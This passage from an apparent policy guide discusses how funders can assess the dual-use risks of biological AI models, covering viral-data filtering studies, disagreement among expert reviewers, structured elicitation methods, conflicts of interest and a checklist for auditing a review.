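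The loss varied widely between virus families. Most of it was in the retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and some other families showed almost none. A reviewer should therefore ask for results on the viruses that worry them most, as well as the averages for viruses in general.

*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, reports a starker effect. Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, out of its training data. On proteins from viruses that infect humans, the model's predictions did not correlate with how well the mutated proteins worked. It still did about as well as the best comparable protein models on bacterial and human proteins. But the developers had no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with, so nobody knows how well the model would have done on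 viruses without the filtering. Maiwald and colleagues' paired models avoid that problem, although they tested only one type of model and trained each version once.

None of this supports a figure as precise as 95%. The tests measure skill at predicting viral proteins, and Maiwald and colleagues point out that no benchmark yet shows how much a loss of that skill reduces risk. They also found that later training on the missing data restored nearly all the lost performance. They conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself, and developers may also need to control access to the model or the data.

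In the example, some of the missing data is the developers' own unpublished measurements, which outsiders can't simply put back. That makes the low estimate more defensible, but only while the measurements stay private. If the developers plan to publish them with their paper, as most biologists would, the reviewers should raise their estimate of the filtered model's risk. Filtering would then be harder to justify, even for a funder with a strict limit.

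Filtering mainly hinders people who study viruses. *ViroBench*, a 2026 set of tests for models of DNA and RNA, includes classifying viruses and predicting which hosts they infect, both of which are useful in an outbreak. It reports that models trained on a wide range of viruses consistently outperform much larger models trained without them. One model with no viral sequences in its training data was still highly competitive, perhaps because animal genomes contain fragments of ancient viruses. This exception suggests that filtering may harm public health less than expected, but also that it may remove less of the risk.

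A narrow filter can preserve some of the benefit. In one of Maiwald and colleagues' mid-sized models, a broad filter left out every viral protein and its close relatives, while a narrower one left out only proteins from viruses that infect humans. The broad filter removed 42 times as many entries but did only about 1.6 times as much damage to performance on viral proteins. The damage from narrower filters was also mostly limited to the virus families they removed. A filter aimed at human viruses might therefore leave most of the livestock benefit intact, except for livestock diseases whose viruses have close relatives that infect people.

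Filtering is harder with text. Protein databases usually record which organism each sequence came from, but a dangerous passage can be anywhere in a large collection of web pages. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) describes a filter for language models that first looks for flagged terms and then passes the matching documents to a trained classifier. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) notes that one such classifier caught 98% of the hazardous biology, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. Developers who used it would discard over 8% of their training data, more than half of it harmless. Developers who train a biological model partly on scientific papers would have the same problem.

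Shilov and colleagues tested an alternative on small language models. They confined the sensitive knowledge to a chosen part of the network during training and deleted that part afterwards. One training run can then produce a full model for vetted users and a reduced one for everyone else.

Releasing both versions of the vaccine and livestock model looks worse than managed access alone. Suppose releasing both saves 4,000 lives through managed access and averts $350 million in farm losses through the open version. If the two versions' risks add up, the chance of a pandemic is 1.5 in 10,000, and the net number of lives saved is 2,500. Compared with managed access alone, releasing both would avert $50 million more in farm losses but save 500 fewer lives on net.

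### How much reviewers disagree

So far the five reviewers have agreed on every estimate, which real reviewers probably wouldn't do. For *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer asked 18 experienced reviewers of dual-use research and 49 synthetic biology students to assess four real projects from iGEM, an international competition for student teams. The projects concerned insect vectors, unusual amino acids, immune escape and psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms. Each participant read a file of four to eight pages about a project, answered questions adapted from US government guidance, and rated the project's overall risk from 1 to 5. Between 8 and 11 of the experienced reviewers assessed each project.

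On two of the four projects, the experts' ratings spanned four of the five points on the scale. The average ratings of three projects did not differ statistically. The experts disagreed with each other as much as the students did. The experts' estimates of how much current synthetic biology could be dual-use research of concern ranged from 3% to 100%.

If each rating stood for ten times as much risk as the one below it, the lowest and highest of four consecutive ratings would differ by a factor of 1,000. In the example, a tenfold increase in risk is enough to turn managed access from a net gain of 3,000 lives into a net loss of 6,000.

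The experts also disagreed about safeguards. They could recommend any of eight measures, such as more training, tighter control of what the team published, or stopping the project. Two randomly chosen experts agreed on about 60% of the measures, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. Agreement was higher on changing or stopping a project (81%), mainly because few experts wanted to do either, and was 53% on the other measures. This disagreement is a bigger problem for AI models than the scattered ratings, because choosing between filtering and managed access means choosing a safeguard.

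The study probably overstates how much a real panel would disagree. The participants worked alone and couldn't ask the teams questions, and the researchers deliberately picked projects that were neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous. But a biological AI model that needs a full review is also likely to be a borderline case, and reviewers who assess it before training have even less information.

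Filling in a detailed form didn't seem to help. The students rated each project's risk after reading about it and again after answering the guidance questions, and on average their ratings didn't change. More encouragingly, people who were excited about a project or thought it very beneficial didn't rate it as less risky.

### Getting better judgments from a panel

Greene, Alexanian and Palmer recommend that each reviewer form a view in private, then explain it in full before any discussion. This takes almost no extra effort, and it stops the first or most senior speaker from setting everyone else's starting point. They also want reviewers to describe on the form the scenario behind each score.

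Some disagreements are about definitions. Students gave the psilocybin project an average risk of 3.5 and experts gave it 1.8, possibly because they disagreed on whether making an illegal drug counts as misuse. Reviewers of the livestock model could similarly disagree on whether a deliberate outbreak among cattle counts as a pandemic, so the funder should settle that in the instructions.

Training can help people use a scale consistently. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, showed some of 75 public health professors a short video about scoring. Those who watched it, including experienced reviewers, scored more accurately and agreed more with each other. Scoring accurately meant choosing the score that matched a written description, which is easier than judging a new proposal. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*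 describes a later trial with real grant reviewers, in which personal reports on their past scoring improved agreement no more than a general report did.

The best training material would probably be completed reviews. Reviewers need to see a past model that a panel put at 1 in 10,000, along with the panel's reasoning about leaks. This is more useful than a scale that defines "high" as "serious potential for misuse," which leaves them guessing. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer suggest that future studies include some projects that are clearly safe and some that are clearly dangerous, and a set of training cases should too.

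For the most important numbers, the funder could use a formal method such as the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Each expert studies the evidence and privately gives an estimate, usually with a lower and an upper bound. The group then discusses the differences, everyone privately revises their figures, and a coordinator combines them. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) cite evidence in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* that structured methods improve expert judgments, and regret that natural resource managers still mostly use informal ones.

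The method doesn't have to take long. For *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates*, which covers how African wildlife fares under different land uses, ecologists attended a one-hour online briefing and then filled in a spreadsheet that had space for comments on each estimate. Their questions at the briefing often led the organizers to change the categories before the estimating began. Researchers have also proposed using the protocol to review scientific papers, and *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) proposes it for trials in rare diseases.

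The protocol has the best record on questions that someone later answers. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that the protocol has helped groups predict which research findings other scientists would be able to replicate. Nobody can check an estimate of a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic that way, so the reviewers would do better to use the protocol on questions that will be answered, such as whether the weights will leak within two years or how well the filtered model will do in tests.

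The rule for combining the estimates can decide the outcome. Suppose the five reviewers put the risk of managed access at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 5,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 100,000. The median is 1 in 10,000, which gives the earlier figure of 3,000 net lives saved. The mean is about 1 in 3,700, because the highest estimate accounts for most of it, and the net figure drops to about 1,300. If all five reviewers put the risk of filtering at 1 in 20,000, managed access is the better option under the median, but filtering is better under the mean.

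The mean is the right choice for an expected-value calculation if each reviewer is equally likely to be correct, but the median is better if the funder suspects that extreme answers are mistakes. Either is defensible, but the funder has to choose before seeing the estimates.

Discussion usually brings estimates closer together. When Parry and colleagues told their forecasters the results of the laboratory trial and showed them each other's forecasts, the range of answers about pandemic risk narrowed noticeably. People can converge on a mistake, so the narrower range doesn't prove the answers got better. In the same project, superforecasters had predicted the trial's results more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology. A panel should probably include someone with a good forecasting record, even if they know little about viruses.

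### Recording dissent and past decisions

A small panel can also be unanimous by luck. Two of the eight experts who answered the question wanted to stop the insect project, and one of eight wanted to stop the psilocybin project. If those shares are typical, a panel of five, the minimum under US policy at the time, has a 0.75⁵ = 24% chance of including nobody who would stop the insect project, and a 0.875⁵ = 51% chance for the psilocybin project. With ten reviewers, the chances fall to 6% and 26%. These figures are rough because eight experts is a tiny sample. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer add that people who already agree tend to become more certain as they talk.

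The funder should therefore keep each reviewer's original scores and publish any dissent with its reasons. The funder can learn what to investigate from a summary like "Four reviewers favored managed access, and one would have refused the model because they expect the weights to leak", but not from an average of the five scores. If the first panel is unanimous about a very risky model, that is a reason to ask a few more people.

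Hanke and colleagues want the anonymized register of past decisions partly for this purpose. If it includes individual scores, researchers can measure how often reviewers agree and rewrite the criteria that cause the most disagreement.

A register is more useful if someone goes back to the entries. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) sets out a process for deciding whether to publish hazardous research findings. Scientists fill in a short form with their proposal, which typically takes under 30 minutes, and a longer one after the work has started, which takes about an hour. They complete both again at the end of the project, and reviewers compare the new answers with the original ones. The framework puts the scores into a five-by-five risk matrix. Such matrices have problems, but a funder can copy the timetable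 without the matrix. For the livestock model, the second review would show whether it could predict immune escape and whether any veterinary laboratory had applied for access.

### Conflicts of interest

The people who know most about a proposed model usually have something to gain from its approval. Hanke and colleagues worry that review bodies may overstate benefits or avoid reviews altogether, and that a company's own board may put commercial interests first. They note that funders are well placed to insist on a review but may lack the expertise to do one.

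Bloomfield and colleagues propose a neutral arbiter for rules on sensitive pathogen data, one that neither funds scientists nor is hostile to them. They object that in the United States the National Institutes of Health has often both funded research and overseen it, while leaving much of the oversight to committees at the scientists' own institutions. They propose instead an independent board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. They also want guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal, because the agency's committees on access to genetic data can take months and their decisions are hard to challenge. Those protections matter for AI models too, because a reviewer with no deadline can block a model they dislike by never finishing the review.

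Bloomfield and colleagues also want rules that leave little room for local judgment, and they criticize policies that ask committees to weigh risks and benefits far outside their expertise, which is a fair criticism of risk-benefit reviews in general. Clear rules work well for deciding which models need a review, since anyone can check whether a dataset is on a list, but they can't determine whether saving a net 1,000 lives is worth a higher chance of a pandemic. Someone has to make that judgment, so it is important to know who they are and what they stand to gain.

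*Co-designing and building an expert-elicited non-parametric Bayesian network model* describes the roles in a formal elicitation, from the people who need the answer to the experts who supply the estimates. It allows one person to have several roles, as long as everyone knows which ones and the organizers limit any bias. In the example, the developers should describe the model and answer questions, but someone else should estimate how many lives it would save. Reviewers who expect to use the model should say so and leave the benefit score to others, as should reviewers from a rival laboratory, who might gain from a refusal. If the funder has already announced a vaccine program that depends on the model, it should ask an outside body to appoint the panel.

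### Checking a finished review

An outsider can't repeat the whole assessment, and some details have to stay secret because they would help someone misuse the model. But the funder can usually publish the table of plans, the ranges of the estimates and the reasons for the decision, and let an independent expert with access to the full file confirm that the summary is accurate. An outsider can then ask these questions:

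1. Does the review compare complete plans, including not building the model?
2. Do the benefits and harms cover the same period and use the same baseline? Ten years of lives saved against one year of risk would make almost any model look good.
3. Can a reader get from the published figures to the recommendation? In the example, this takes a few lines of arithmetic.
4. Does the review say which estimates would change the answer, and by how much they would have to change? "Managed access, unless the chance of a leak is above 20%" is something a critic can argue with.
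5. Did anyone try to defeat the safeguards? A low risk for a filtered model needs test results from after further training as well as before it.
6. Did the funder set its risk limit, and its rule for combining estimates, before it saw the proposal?
7. Does the review give the reviewers' separate estimates from before and after their discussion, with the reasons for any dissent? If five people gave identical answers, they may not have worked independently.
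8. Who estimated the benefits, and would they gain from approval?
9. Does each condition have a date, a person responsible, and a result that would change the decision? "The developers will monitor misuse" has none of these. "An outside auditor will report on security before launch, and the funder will switch to the filtered version if the chance of a leak is above 20%" has all three.
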